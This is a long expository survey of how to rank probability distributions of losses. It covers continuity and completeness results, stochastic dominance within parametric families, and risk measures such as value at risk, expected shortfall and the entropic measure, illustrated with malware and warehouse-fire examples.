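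Removing a point from the middle of a line segment cuts it in two. This is why the real numbers have a continuous total order, and why distributions over only two possible losses have one too. In general, a connected space with such an order has at most two points whose removal leaves it connected, which *Hyperspace Selections Avoiding Points* (2021) describes as well known. Removing any single point from the triangle leaves it connected, so the triangle has no such order.

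According to *Binary Relations in Mathematical Economics* (Khan and Uyanık, 2020), Samuel Eilenberg proved in 1941 that a connected space with at least two points has a continuous total order exactly when the set of ordered pairs of different points is disconnected. A total order divides these pairs into those whose first member is better and those whose second member is. Swapping the members of a pair moves it from one group to the other, so no total order can be continuous if two points can gradually trade places without ever meeting.

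Two counters can't exchange places on a line segment without meeting, but in the triangle they can. One counter starts at the certain loss of 1 and the other at the certain loss of 2. The first slides along an edge to the certain loss of 3, the second slides to the certain loss of 1, and the first then slides to the certain loss of 2. The counters have changed places, so their ranking must have changed somewhere on the way, although they were never at the same distribution.

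Any class of distributions that is closed under mixing and contains three distributions not on one line also contains the triangle between them. A class that is closed under mixing and has a continuous total order is therefore at most a line segment, such as the mixtures of A and B in all proportions. Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, prove this in a more abstract setting and also show that the order must run along the segment in one direction or the other. Their proof assumes continuity only along mixtures of two distributions, so the result does not depend on how one measures closeness between distributions in general. A class that is not closed under mixing may still have a continuous total order. Losses that are certain, for example, can be ordered by size.

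This affects the contrast that Rass and colleagues draw between the full space and their restricted class. Their class contains every distribution over the losses 1, 2 and 3, so it has no continuous total order, and neither does the full space. If the order need not be continuous, both have one. *Correction* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2025) adds conditions to one lemma and two theorems but leaves the statement about the full space unchanged.

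### Giving up completeness

No ranking of the triangle can be complete, transitive, continuous and free of ties. Dominance is not complete, and it must also violate part of continuity.

Continuity can mean that strict rankings still hold after small changes, or that weak rankings still hold in the limit. These two forms are equivalent for complete rankings but not for incomplete ones. David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that a transitive ranking of a connected space is complete if it satisfies both forms and ranks at least one pair strictly. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, combine this result with Eilenberg's work and generalise both.

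A and B show why Schmeidler's theorem is true. Suppose a transitive ranking satisfies both forms of continuity and puts A and B above a certain loss of 3, but leaves A and B unranked against each other. As we mix a growing share of A into the certain loss of 3, the mixture starts out worse than both A and B and ends as A. Let T be the first mixture that is no longer worse than both. By continuity, A and B are each at least as good as T, so T must tie with one of them. If T ties with A, then B is at least as good as A, and if T ties with B, then A is at least as good as B. Either way, the ranking compares A and B, which contradicts the assumption.

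This argument does not apply to first-order dominance, because small changes can undo its strict rankings. B dominates an even mixture of A and a sure loss of 3. B and the mixture both have a 0.70 chance of a loss greater than 1, and B has the smaller chance of a loss greater than 2. With any larger share of A, the mixture's chance of a loss greater than 1 falls below 0.70, and neither dominates the other. Galaabaatar and colleagues call rankings with this weakness *fragile*.

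One could instead call a loss better only if its exceedance probabilities at 1 and at 2 are both strictly lower. Small changes never undo these rankings, but the rule does not rank a certain loss of 1 against a certain loss of 2, because neither can exceed 2. If the second action has any chance of a loss of 3, however small, the rule ranks the first as better. In the same paper's terminology, rankings that disappear in the limit like this are *flimsy*. Most people would find the failure to rank the two certain losses harder to accept than the fragility of dominance.

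### Accepting ties

A ranking of the triangle with both forms of continuity must have ties. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem shows that if the ranking is also complete and transitive and satisfies independence, it ranks distributions by expected disutility with a single disutility function. The distributions that tie then lie on parallel line segments across the triangle. For the mean, one of these segments runs from a sure loss of 2 to the even chance of losing 1 or 3.

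With more possible losses, the sets of tied distributions have more dimensions. The distributions of the number of infected nodes, from 1 to 20, form a 19-dimensional shape, and ranking them by their mean produces ties across entire 18-dimensional slices of it. The same is true of any other expected disutility that doesn't give every loss the same value. Other *risk measures*, which also give each distribution a single number, differ mainly in which distributions they tie.

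Whether this matters depends on the purpose. If a company cares only about its average loss, a tie between a certain loss of 2 and the gamble is correct. If it dislikes risk, the mean is the wrong measure, and a convex disutility function would rank the certain loss as better. That function will tie other pairs, but the company may be indifferent between those.

### Giving up continuity

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, expected utility theory gives each distribution a list of expected utilities instead of one, and compares the lists lexicographically. According to *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989), a ranking of distributions over n possible outcomes has this form exactly when it is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, and the list never needs more than n − 1 entries. *A Study of Lexicographic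 Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation of Hausner's result.

For three losses and no ties, two expected disutilities, compared in order, are enough. Under independence, whether a change in the probabilities is an improvement depends only on its direction in the triangle. The opposite of an improvement is a deterioration, and by transitivity, two improvements combined are again an improvement. The directions in a plane form a circle, so the improvements fill half of it, including exactly one of the two opposite directions at the ends of that half. The first expected disutility determines which directions are improvements, except for the two at the ends, and the second determines which of those two is an improvement. In the mean-first order, the two end directions are the changes that leave the mean the same, and the improvement is the one that moves probability from losses of 1 and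 3 to a loss of 2.

All the total orders met so far follow this pattern on the triangle:

| Ranking | Compared first | Compared if the first is equal | Better of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-first | Mean | Second moment | A |
| Rational numbers, list starting with 1 | Chance of a loss greater than 1 | Chance of a loss greater than 2 | A |
| Rational numbers, list starting with 2 | Chance of a loss greater than 2 | Chance of a loss greater than 1 | B |

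The cautious rule compares the chance of a loss of 3 and then the mean. This is the same as the last ranking because, when two distributions have the same chance of a loss of 3, the one with the lower mean also has the lower chance of a loss greater than 1.

Giving up continuity in this way gives a ranking without ties in theory, but little extra guidance in practice. The second criterion matters only when two actions have exactly the same mean, which seldom happens when probabilities are estimated from data. A company that adopts the mean-first order will therefore nearly always get the same advice as from the mean alone.

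Another drawback, which Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954, is that some lexicographic orders have no *numerical representation*: no assignment of one real number to each item reproduces the order. The mean-first order on the triangle is an example. For every mean strictly between 1 and 3, we can choose two distributions with that mean, one better than the other. A numerical representation would assign them two different numbers, with an interval between them. Intervals for different means could not overlap, because the mean takes priority. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, so there would be at least as many rational numbers as means between 1 and 3. This is impossible because the rational numbers can be put in a list, while there are too many real numbers between 1 and 3 to list.

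Without independence, a total order can have a numerical representation. For example, one can combine the values of the distribution function at 1 and 2 by alternating their digits after the decimal point, so that A's 0.60 and 0.85 become 0.6805 and B's 0.30 and 0.90 become 0.3900. Treating larger numbers as better ranks the whole triangle without ties and agrees with first-order dominance, because raising either value of the distribution function raises the combined number. This ranking must violate independence, because a ranking without ties that satisfies independence needs two levels and so has no numerical representation. The number also has no meaning that could justify a decision.

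When a loss can take infinitely many values, the list of expected utilities may have to be infinite, as it is in the mean-first order. Some authors use hyperreal numbers instead of lists. These extend the real numbers with infinitely small and infinitely large elements. Constructing them also requires an arbitrary choice, that of a *free ultrafilter*, and the resulting order of losses can depend on which one is chosen.

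Some people want a discontinuous ranking. Blume and colleagues describe a policy, studied by the economist John Chipman, that first minimises the probability of ruin and then maximises expected wealth among options with the same probability of ruin. The company that a loss of 3 would bankrupt might well adopt it. Galaabaatar and colleagues report that Aumann found continuity "very compelling" but accepted that a lexicographic order may sometimes be the most convenient model.

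### Giving up transitivity

A natural way to compare two actions is to ask which is more likely to cause the smaller loss. Suppose the losses of P, Q and R are independent, as if each came from a three-sided die. Q's loss is smaller than P's in five of the nine equally likely pairs. R's loss is smaller than Q's with the same probability, 5/9, and so is P's compared with R's. Q therefore beats P, R beats Q, and P beats R. A company that paid a small fee for each apparent improvement could go round this cycle forever, like the stamp collector.

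The rule also conflicts with risk aversion, because it puts P ahead of R even though R second-order dominates P. It counts how often one loss is smaller than the other and ignores the size of the difference. The gap of 6 when P's loss is 9 and R's is 3 counts no more than the gap of 1 when P's loss is 2 and R's is 3.

*Intransitive Dice* (Morrison, 2013) recounts that Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła noticed such cycles in 1959. Martin Gardner made them popular in 1970 with four dice invented by Bradley Efron, each of which beats the next in the cycle with probability 2/3. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) gives the upper limit on the smallest winning probability in a cycle of independent quantities. The limit is about 0.618 for three quantities and rises towards 3/4, without reaching it, as the cycle gets longer.

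Cycles are common even among dice chosen at random. *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive* (2022) considers random dice with n sides, numbered between 1 and n and all with the same average. If die A beats die B and B beats die C, the probability that A beats C is only about 1/2 when n is large. So for losses with equal means, the first two comparisons barely help predict the third.

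Every complete and continuous ranking of the triangle has ties, even a non-transitive one, because the proof that removed Z from the triangle never used transitivity. For example, preferring the action more likely to have the smaller loss gives a complete and continuous ranking there, but it ties a certain loss of 2 with an even chance of losing 1 or 3, as the mean does. A company could avoid cycles by calling an action better only if its loss is smaller with probability at least 3/4, but this would leave many pairs unranked, including those among P, Q and R.

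## Which families does dominance itself rank completely?

First-order dominance leaves many pairs of distributions unranked, but it ranks every pair in some families, called *chains*. Dominance never ties two different distributions, so on a chain it is a total order, and everyone who prefers small losses to large ones agrees with it. Most known chains have one *parameter*, a number that identifies a member of the family. In *Ordered Families of Distributions*, Lehmann (1955) compared several precise versions of the idea that a larger parameter goes with larger values of the random quantity.

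### Chains built from one or two distributions

All actions with the same two possible losses, such as 1 and 3, form a chain. They differ only in the chance of the larger loss, and the action with the smaller chance dominates. The mixtures of any two distributions also form a chain if one of the two dominates the other. For example, mixing more of C into A raises the chance of a loss greater than 1 from 0.40 towards 0.70, and the chance of a loss greater than 2 from 0.15 towards 0.20. Each mixture therefore dominates every mixture that contains more of C.

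Shifted copies of a single distribution form a chain, whatever its shape. Suppose a repair takes a random time and each supplier adds a fixed delivery time. For any given repair time, the supplier with the shorter delivery finishes first, and this coupling proves dominance. Rescaled copies of a positive loss form a chain for a similar reason. If workshops charge by the hour, the one with the lower rate is cheaper for any number of hours. This argument fails if the loss can be negative, because doubling such a loss also doubles the possible gain.

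### Monotone likelihood ratios

For many standard families, the easiest test uses the *likelihood ratio* of two losses X and Y. This is the probability of a loss x under X divided by its probability under Y, using densities if the losses are continuous. If the ratio never rises as x increases, X is smaller than Y in the *likelihood-ratio order*, so X first-order dominates Y.

To prove this, write f and g for the probabilities under X and Y, and choose any level t. Let x be a loss up to t and y a loss above t. Because the ratio never rises, f(y)/g(y) is at most f(x)/g(x), so f(y)g(x) is at most f(x)g(y). Adding up these inequalities over all such x and y gives

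P(X > t) · P(Y ≤ t) ≤ P(X ≤ t) · P(Y > t).

Adding P(X > t) · P(Y > t) to both sides turns the left side into P(X > t) and the right side into P(Y > t). So X is no more likely than Y to exceed any level t. *On Stochastic Orders and Total Positivity* (Dümbgen and Mösching, 2022) gives a version of this proof that covers all distributions, including those that are partly discrete and partly continuous.

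Three common families pass the test. The *exponential* distribution describes a waiting time, such as the length of a power cut, when the chance that it ends in the next minute does not depend on how long it has lasted. The *Poisson* distribution describes the number of incidents when there are many independent opportunities for one, each with a small chance of producing it. The *binomial* distribution describes how many of n nodes malware infects if it infects each independently with probability p.

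| Family | Parameters of X and Y | Likelihood ratio at x, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Means m₁ < m₂ | exp(−(1/m₁ − 1/m₂)x) |
| Poisson | Means λ₁ < λ₂ | (λ₁/λ₂)^x |
| Binomial, same n | Probabilities p₁ < p₂ | (p₁(1 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₁)))^x |

Each ratio falls as x increases, so each family is a chain. *Stochastic ordering of classical discrete distributions* (Klenke and Mattner, 2009) also describes a coupling for binomials with the same n. Each node gets a random number between 0 and 1 and counts as infected if that number is at most p. Raising p can then add infected nodes but never remove any.

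Dominance does not imply the likelihood-ratio order. A dominates C, but the ratio of A's probability to C's is 2 at a loss of 1, 0.5 at a loss of 2 and 0.75 at a loss of 3. This matters if the company learns before choosing that the loss will be greater than 1 whichever action it takes. The chance of a loss of 3 is then 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%, under A and 0.20/0.70, or about 29%, under C, so C is then the better action.

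The likelihood-ratio order rules out such reversals. Dümbgen and Mösching prove that it holds exactly when, for every interval, X still dominates Y once we learn that both losses lie in that interval. The *hazard-rate order* requires this only when we learn that both losses exceed a given level, whatever that level is. It is named after the *hazard rate* of a waiting time. For a power cut, this is the rate at which it ends, given how long it has already lasted. Belzunce, Martínez-Riquelme and Pereda (2022) note in *Sufficient Conditions for Some Stochastic Orders of Discrete Random Variables* that the likelihood-ratio order implies the hazard-rate order, which implies first-order dominance.

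### Weaker conditions

A likelihood ratio that first rises and then falls can also be enough if the losses have a lower limit. Derbazi (2026), in *Stochastic Ordering under Weaker Likelihood-Ratio Shape Conditions*, proves that X then dominates Y exactly when the ratio is at least 1 at that limit. The same check settles the hazard-rate order. Dominance follows because X has more probability than Y on small losses and less from some point on, so the gap between their distribution functions grows from zero and then shrinks back to zero without changing sign.

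For example, let X be the absolute value of a standard normal variable, and let Y be exponential with mean 2. The ratio of X's density to Y's is about 1.60 at zero, rises to about 1.81 at 0.5 and then falls. The rise rules out the likelihood-ratio order, but X still dominates because the ratio exceeds 1 at zero and falls only after its single peak. Klenke and Mattner had used the ratio's shape similarly for discrete losses, with a second check at the upper end. Belzunce and colleagues showed that the second check is unnecessary when the ratio rises and then falls.

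These results compare one pair at a time. Derbazi (2026), in *Kernel Characterisations of Stochastic Orders Within Parametric Density Families*, gives conditions for a whole family whose probabilities vary smoothly with a parameter. They use the *score*, which is the rate at which the logarithm of the probability of a loss x changes as the parameter rises. The average score over losses of at least x is the rate at which the logarithm of the chance of such a loss changes. Larger parameters therefore give larger losses, in the sense of first-order dominance, exactly when this average is at least zero for every x and every parameter value. For the likelihood-ratio order, the score itself must never fall as x increases.

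The difference between the two conditions matters for losses that are often zero. Suppose most days have no incident, and the loss on the other days is exponential. If the chance of an incident is fixed, each exceedance probability is the exponential one multiplied by that chance, so the family is still a chain. But the likelihood ratio of mean 1 to mean 2 is 1 at zero, jumps to 2 just above zero and then falls, so the likelihood-ratio order no longer holds.

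### What a second parameter does

A normal distribution has two parameters, its mean μ and its standard deviation σ. The value of its distribution function at x depends only on (x − μ)/σ, the distance of x from the mean in standard deviations. Two normal distribution functions with different standard deviations are therefore equal where (x − μ₁)/σ₁ = (x − μ₂)/σ₂, which gives

x = (μ₁σ₂ − μ₂σ₁)/(σ₂ − σ₁).

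They always cross at this point, so first-order dominance ranks two normal losses only if their standard deviations are equal.

With means of 5 and 6 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the crossing is at (5 × 2 − 6 × 1)/(2 − 1) = 4, one standard deviation below each mean. Above 4, the first loss has the lower exceedance probabilities. For example, it has about a 0.1% chance of exceeding 8, compared with 16% for the second loss. Below 4, the order is reversed, so the second loss has a 2.3% chance of being at most 2, compared with 0.1% for the first. This reversal is enough to prevent dominance, although few people would choose the second loss because of it.

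The crossing may lie where almost no losses occur. If the standard deviation is always one fifth of the mean, the normal losses are rescaled copies of each other, and the distribution functions of any two cross at zero. The chance of a loss below zero is about 3 in 10 million. Because of that small chance, first-order dominance ranks none of these pairs, though it would rank all of them if the losses could not be negative.

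Second-order dominance ranks many more pairs of normal losses. One normal loss second-order dominates another if and only if neither its mean nor its standard deviation is larger, which follows from the test for distribution functions that cross only once. According to *Stochastic Orderings of Multivariate Elliptical Distributions* (Yin, 2019), the same rule holds for other symmetric families whose members differ only in location and spread.

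By this rule, lines of equal standard deviation are the only curves in the plane of means and standard deviations that are chains under first-order dominance. Under second-order dominance, a curve is a chain if neither number falls as the other rises along it, so lines of equal mean are chains too. If one number falls as the other rises, no two losses on the curve are ranked. For example, if one loss has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 and another has mean 6 and standard deviation 1, neither dominates the other.

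A similar result holds for beta distributions, which often describe proportions, such as the share of a network that is out of service. *A lattice approach to the Beta distribution induced by stochastic dominance* (2021) proves that second-order dominance completely ranks beta distributions with the same mean, and that the one with the smaller variance is better. Outside such families, means and variances are not enough to establish dominance. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) credits Liu with the result that no conditions on finitely many moments guarantee dominance, apart from special cases such as losses known with certainty.

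For binomial losses, a second parameter does less damage to first-order dominance. Let X have n₁ nodes and infection probability p₁, and let Y have n₂ and p₂, with both probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Klenke and Mattner show that X dominates Y exactly when

n₁ ≤ n₂ and (1 − p₁)^n₁ ≥ (1 − p₂)^n₂.

In other words, the largest possible number of infections must be no higher under X, and the chance of no infection must be no lower. Both conditions are clearly necessary, and together they are sufficient. From k infections to k + 1, the likelihood ratio is multiplied by a constant times (n₁ − k)/(n₂ − k). If n₁ is at most n₂, this factor never rises with k, so once the likelihood ratio starts to fall, it never rises again. Since the ratio is at least 1 at zero infections, it stays below 1 once it falls below 1, which implies dominance. Klenke and Mattner point out that a more general result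 by Proschan and Sethuraman already contained this condition.

Suppose that malware infects each node of a 10-node network with probability 0.3, and each node of a 20-node network with probability p. How large p must be for the smaller network to be at least as good depends on the ranking:

| Ranking | Smallest p |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.150 |
| First-order dominance | 0.163 |
| Hazard-rate order | 0.163 |
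| Likelihood-ratio order | 0.176 |

The hazard-rate threshold follows from a proof by Belzunce and colleagues that the hazard-rate order holds for binomials whenever dominance does. At p = 0.16, the larger network has the higher mean (3.2 against 3.0) but also the higher chance of no infection (3.1% against 2.8%), so dominance does not rank the two. The larger network never dominates, however small p is, because it can always have more than 10 infections.

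### What the restriction costs

A mixture of distributions from one family usually falls outside that family. Suppose the length of a repair is exponential, but the company doesn't know whether its mean is one day or three days and considers both equally likely. The length then follows an even mixture of two exponential distributions, which is not exponential. Dominance doesn't rank this mixture against an exponential repair time with a mean of two days, because a repair that follows the mixture is less likely to last more than one day (54% against 61%) but more likely to last more than six (6.9% against 5.0%). Adding all mixtures to a chain rarely produces another chain, because a chain that is closed under mixing is at most a line segment, by the connectedness argument for the triangle.

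Combining two chains does not always produce a chain either. For example, a binomial loss with n = 20 and p = 0.1, which has mean 2, is unranked against every Poisson loss with a mean below about 2.11. A Poisson loss cannot dominate the binomial because it has no upper limit. By another of Klenke and Mattner's conditions, the binomial dominates a Poisson loss exactly when the chance of no infection is at least as high under the binomial, which requires a Poisson mean of at least about 2.11.

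The options in a real decision seldom have loss distributions from the same family. For instance, there is no reason to expect the loss from publishing a security incident and the loss from keeping it secret to differ in only one parameter. Even if both losses were normally distributed, their standard deviations, estimated from data, would almost never be exactly equal, so first-order dominance would almost never rank the two options.

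The company could assume a family anyway, but that choice may then determine the result. Dümbgen and Mösching compare two losses with means 1 and 3 and variances 1 and 6. If both are normal, their distribution functions cross at about −0.38, and neither dominates. If both instead follow *gamma* distributions, a common model for positive losses, with the same means and variances, the first is smaller in the likelihood-ratio order and therefore dominates.

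## What is gained and lost by ranking with a single number?

One way to make every pair of loss distributions comparable is to assume that all losses come from one family, but that assumption is restrictive. It is easier to calculate a number from each distribution, such as its mean, and prefer the distribution with the lower number. Every rule of this kind gives a total preorder of the distributions for which the number exists.

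Some numbers give unreasonable rankings. The *mean–variance criterion*, familiar from portfolio selection, adds a fixed multiple of the variance to the mean. With a multiple of 2, an even chance of losing 1 or 3 scores 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, while a certain loss of 3 scores 3. The criterion ranks the certain loss as better, although the gamble never loses more and may lose less. The other measures below avoid this mistake because they never give the higher number to a loss that first-order dominates the other.

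### Expected disutility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern published a proof in 1947 that, at least when the list of possible losses is finite, a ranking is complete, transitive, continuous and satisfies independence if and only if it ranks by expected disutility. The disutility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a computer-checked proof of the theorem.

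The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making Under Risk* compares every distribution with gambles between the best and the worst loss. For example, if the possible losses are 1, 2 and 3, each gamble loses 3 with some probability t and otherwise loses 1. Independence implies that a larger t makes the gamble worse, and continuity implies that every distribution is exactly as bad as one of these gambles. The distribution's disutility is the t of that gamble.

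Let u be the disutility of a sure loss of 2. Independence lets us replace the loss of 2 in any distribution with a gamble that loses 3 with probability u and otherwise loses 1, without changing the distribution's rank. Action A then loses 3 with probability 0.15 + 0.25u and otherwise loses 1, while B loses 3 with probability 0.10 + 0.60u and otherwise loses 1. A is better exactly when u is above 1/7. This agrees with the earlier condition, because at u = 1/7 the step from 2 to 3 is six times as bad as the step from 1 to 2.

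The same reasoning explains why the ties form parallel segments across the triangle of distributions. *The Early Debates*, on the HET Website, credits this diagram to the economist Jacob Marschak. Continuity produces the first tie, between the corner P, a certain loss of 2, and the point Q on the opposite edge where a loss of 3 has probability u. Independence produces the others. If we mix P with Q, and Q with itself, in the same proportion, the results tie. Since Q mixed with itself is still Q, every point on the segment from P to Q ties with Q. If we mix both P and Q with a certain loss of 1, again in the same proportion, we get a shorter segment parallel to the first, whose points also tie with each other. Mixing with a certain loss of 3 instead gives the parallel segments on the other side of the first.

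Together these segments cover the triangle, and only a certain loss of 1 and a certain loss of 3 tie with nothing else.

### Value at risk

*Value at risk* at level p is the p-quantile of the loss, the smallest amount x such that the loss is at most x with probability at least p. At 90% it is 3 for A and 2 for B, so B is better. But if B's chance of a loss of 3 rose from 0.100 to 0.101, its value at risk would jump to 3 and the two actions would tie, so the ranking is not continuous.

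Value at risk can also conflict with second-order dominance. Suppose a company keeps goods worth 100 in a warehouse that has a 4% chance of burning down this year. It could instead move half of them to a second warehouse with an independent 4% risk. The expected loss is 4 either way. Every risk-averse company should be willing to split the goods, because a convex disutility of the average of two losses is at most the average of their disutilities.

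But splitting the goods raises value at risk at 95% from 0 to 50. The chance of any loss is 4% with one warehouse, which is below the 5% excluded at this level, but 7.84% with two. Value at risk does not depend on how much burns in the excluded cases, so a company that minimises it has a reason to concentrate its risk.

### Expected shortfall

*Expected shortfall* at level p is the average loss in the worst 1 − p of cases, or equivalently the average of the quantiles above level p. If several cases at the cutoff have the same loss, only enough of them count to make up the share 1 − p. For example, the worst 15% of cases under B consist of the 10% with a loss of 3 and another 5% with a loss of 2. Expected shortfall at 85% is therefore (0.10 × 3 + 0.05 × 2)/0.15 = 2.67 for B. It is 3.00 for A, so B is better by this measure.

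At 50% the ranking is the other way round:

- A: (0.15 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.10 × 1)/0.50 = 2.10
- B: (0.10 × 3 + 0.40 × 2)/0.50 = 2.20

The change comes at a level of 55%. At levels of 90% and above, the worst cases under both actions are all losses of 3, so the actions tie.

Another formula, due to Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev, connects expected shortfall with second-order dominance. It gives expected shortfall as the smallest value, over all amounts m, of

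m + (expected excess over m)/(1 − p).

Here m can be read as money set aside in advance, and 1/(1 − p) as the price of each unit of loss that m does not cover. If one loss has an expected excess over m no higher than another's for every m, its expected shortfall is also no higher at every p. Wang and Zitikis (2020) note in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall* that the converse is also true, so a loss second-order dominates another if its expected shortfall is no higher at every p. In the warehouse example, splitting the goods lowers expected shortfall at 95% from 80 to 51.6.

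The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, has replaced value at risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5% as its standard measure of market risk. According to Wang and Zitikis, the Committee's official reason was to capture "tail risk" more prudently. Neither measure would help our company choose between A and B, since each measure equals 3 for both.

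Expected shortfall violates independence. Suppose an accident with probability 0.20 would cause a loss of 3 whichever action the company takes, and that otherwise A and B have their usual probabilities. Expected shortfall at 50% is then 2.64 for A and 2.56 for B, so B is better, although A was better when no accident was possible. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present independence as a form of consistency over time: if a coin toss may replace either of two options with the same third option, that should not change which of the two anyone prefers. A company that minimises expected shortfall may plan to take B and then want to switch to A when it learns that no accident has happened.

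### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions for a measure of risk and called the measures that satisfy them *coherent*. For losses, the conditions are:

- *Monotonicity*: if one loss is never greater than another, its number is no higher.
- *Translation invariance*: adding a certain loss of c raises the number by c.
- *Positive homogeneity*: multiplying the loss by a positive factor multiplies the number by the same factor.
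- *Subadditivity*: the number for the sum of two losses is at most the sum of their numbers.

A subadditive measure never penalises diversification. Value at risk satisfies the other three conditions but not subadditivity. In the warehouse example, value at risk at the 95% level is 0 for one full warehouse but 100 for two full warehouses together. Expected shortfall, the mean and the worst possible loss are all coherent. Any weighted average of coherent measures is also coherent, so the four conditions leave many candidates.

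Wang and Zitikis showed that, for losses with a finite mean, the expected shortfalls are exactly the measures that satisfy four axioms and give a sure loss of 1 the number 1. The first two axioms are monotonicity and the requirement that the number depend only on the loss's distribution. The third, *prudence*, requires that when approximations of a loss converge to it, their numbers do not converge to a value below the loss's own number. The fourth, *no reward for concentration*, requires that for some stress event, such as a financial crisis, the number for the sum of two losses equals the sum of their numbers whenever both losses take their largest values in that event. The level p of the expected shortfall is 1 minus the probability of that event.

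Expected shortfall satisfies the fourth axiom because, if the worst 1 − p of cases are the same for both losses, they are also the worst cases for the sum, and averages over the same cases add up. Value at risk does not satisfy it, as a simplified version of Wang and Zitikis's example shows. In nine years out of ten, exactly one of a company's two branches loses 1, and each branch is equally likely to have the loss. In the tenth year, a disaster makes both lose 1. Value at risk at 90% is 1 for each branch and 1 for the two together, as if having two branches reduced the risk from the disaster. Expected shortfall at 90% is 1 for each branch and 2 for the two together.

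Losses sometimes peak together in practice. Wang and Zitikis report that in 2009 the S&P 500, the NASDAQ and the Dow Jones index had their largest losses on the same 6 of 252 trading days. In other periods, they found this pattern only sometimes, and only approximately.

The fourth axiom is about sums of numbers, which suits a regulator who adds up capital requirements. It is stronger than a ranking needs, because replacing every number by its exponential leaves the ranking unchanged but destroys the additivity. *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a different axiom, *concentration aversion*. If the individual losses in two portfolios have the same distributions, the portfolio whose losses peak together in the stress event must rank no better than the other. Every measure that satisfies this axiom is a function of the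 mean and the expected shortfall at one level. Adding monotonicity, translation invariance and prudence leaves only expected shortfall.

### The entropic measure

Positive homogeneity is questionable for a company that can absorb a loss of 3 but not a loss of 6, because doubling a loss may then make it far more than twice as bad. The *entropic measure* with parameter s > 0,

K_s(X) = (1/s) log E[exp(sX)],

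does not have this property. It ranks losses in the same way as the exponential disutility exp(sx), which also described the mean-first order when s was very small. The logarithm and the division by s convert the expected disutility into a *certainty equivalent*, the certain loss that is exactly as bad as X. For bounded losses, K_s(X) approaches the mean as s falls to 0 and the worst possible loss as s grows.

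Since the entropic measure comes from an increasing, convex disutility function, it agrees with first- and second-order dominance and satisfies independence. It is not coherent. With s = 1, an even chance of losing 1 or 3 has an entropic measure of 2.43, and doubling the loss raises this to 5.33, which is more than twice as much. Such a doubled loss is also the sum of two identical losses, so subadditivity fails as well. (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, call the entropic measure coherent, but it does not meet the definition given by Artzner and colleagues.)

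Diversification still lowers the measure in the warehouse example. Splitting a risk evenly between two independent copies of it has the same effect as halving s. With s = 0.05, the measure falls from 38.6 for one warehouse to 14.8 for two.

The entropic measure is also additive over independent losses. If X and Y are independent, the expected value of exp(s(X + Y)) is the product of the expected values of exp(sX) and exp(sY), and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. An independent loss that the company faces whichever option it chooses therefore adds the same amount to the measure of both options and cannot change their ranking.

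Under expected shortfall, a loss unrelated to the choice between A and B can change their ranking. Suppose a fire has a 15% chance of adding 10 to the company's loss, whichever action it takes. The worst 15% of cases are then exactly the cases with a fire, so expected shortfall at 85% is 10 plus the action's mean loss. That is 11.55 for A and 11.80 for B, which makes A better, although B was better at this level without the fire. To apply expected shortfall to its total loss, the company therefore needs to know about risks that have nothing to do with the choice.

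### Which measures are additive?

Mu and colleagues call a measure a *monotone additive statistic* if it is additive over independent losses, agrees with first-order dominance and equals the loss when the loss is certain. Neither additivity nor agreement with dominance implies the other, since the median agrees with dominance but is not additive, and the variance is additive but disagrees with dominance. They showed that, for bounded losses, the monotone additive statistics are exactly the weighted averages of entropic measures. The weights may fall on any value of s, including zero (the mean), infinity (the largest possible loss) and negative values, which represent a liking for risk.

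A key step in the proof is that adding the same independent loss to two risks can make one dominate the other when neither did before. In the paper's example, X is a loss of 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0, while Y is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.6 and 0.4, where a negative loss is a gain. The distribution functions of X and Y cross, so neither dominates. But if we toss a coin and add 0.2 to both losses on heads and subtract 0.2 from both on tails, Y with the coin toss dominates X with the coin toss. The toss adds the same amount to an additive measure of either loss, so any such measure that agrees with dominance must give Y a number no higher than X's.

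Mu and colleagues prove that a suitable extra loss exists whenever one of two losses has the lower entropic measure for every s, including the limits at zero and at plus and minus infinity. A monotone additive statistic can therefore depend only on the entropic measures, and a further argument shows that it must be an average of them. No suitable extra loss exists for A and B, because A has the lower mean but B has the lower entropic measure for every s above 1.79.

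A measure in this class agrees with second-order dominance exactly when it gives no weight to negative values of s. Attitudes to risk can be mixed, for example when the loss is time. Someone may prefer a certain wait of 1 day for a reward to a 1% risk of waiting 100 days and a 99% chance of getting it at once. The same person may prefer a 99% risk of waiting 100 days and a 1% chance of getting the reward at once to a certain wait of 99 days. Within each choice, both options have the same average wait, so this person avoids risk in the first choice and seeks it in the second. An equal average of the measures for s = 1 and s = −1 fits both choices, because it rates the two risky options as equivalent to certain waits of 47.7 and 52.3 days. Mu and colleagues cite an experiment with five choices of this general kind, in which about 85% of the subjects sometimes avoided risk and sometimes sought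 it.

Additivity also matters when people in a company decide separately. Suppose one manager minimises the mean and accepts an even chance of losing 1 or 3 instead of a certain loss of 2.1. Another manager, who minimises the entropic measure with s = 1, faces an independent choice between a certain loss of 2.2 and another gamble with the same odds and losses. She takes the certain loss because the gamble's entropic measure is 2.43. Together they lose 3.2 or 5.2 with equal probability. If each had made the opposite choice, they would have lost 3.1 or 5.1 with the same probabilities. Mu and colleagues prove that separate choices never lead to a dominated total if and only if everyone uses the same monotone additive statistic, provided that preferences are continuous and any certain extra loss makes an option worse.

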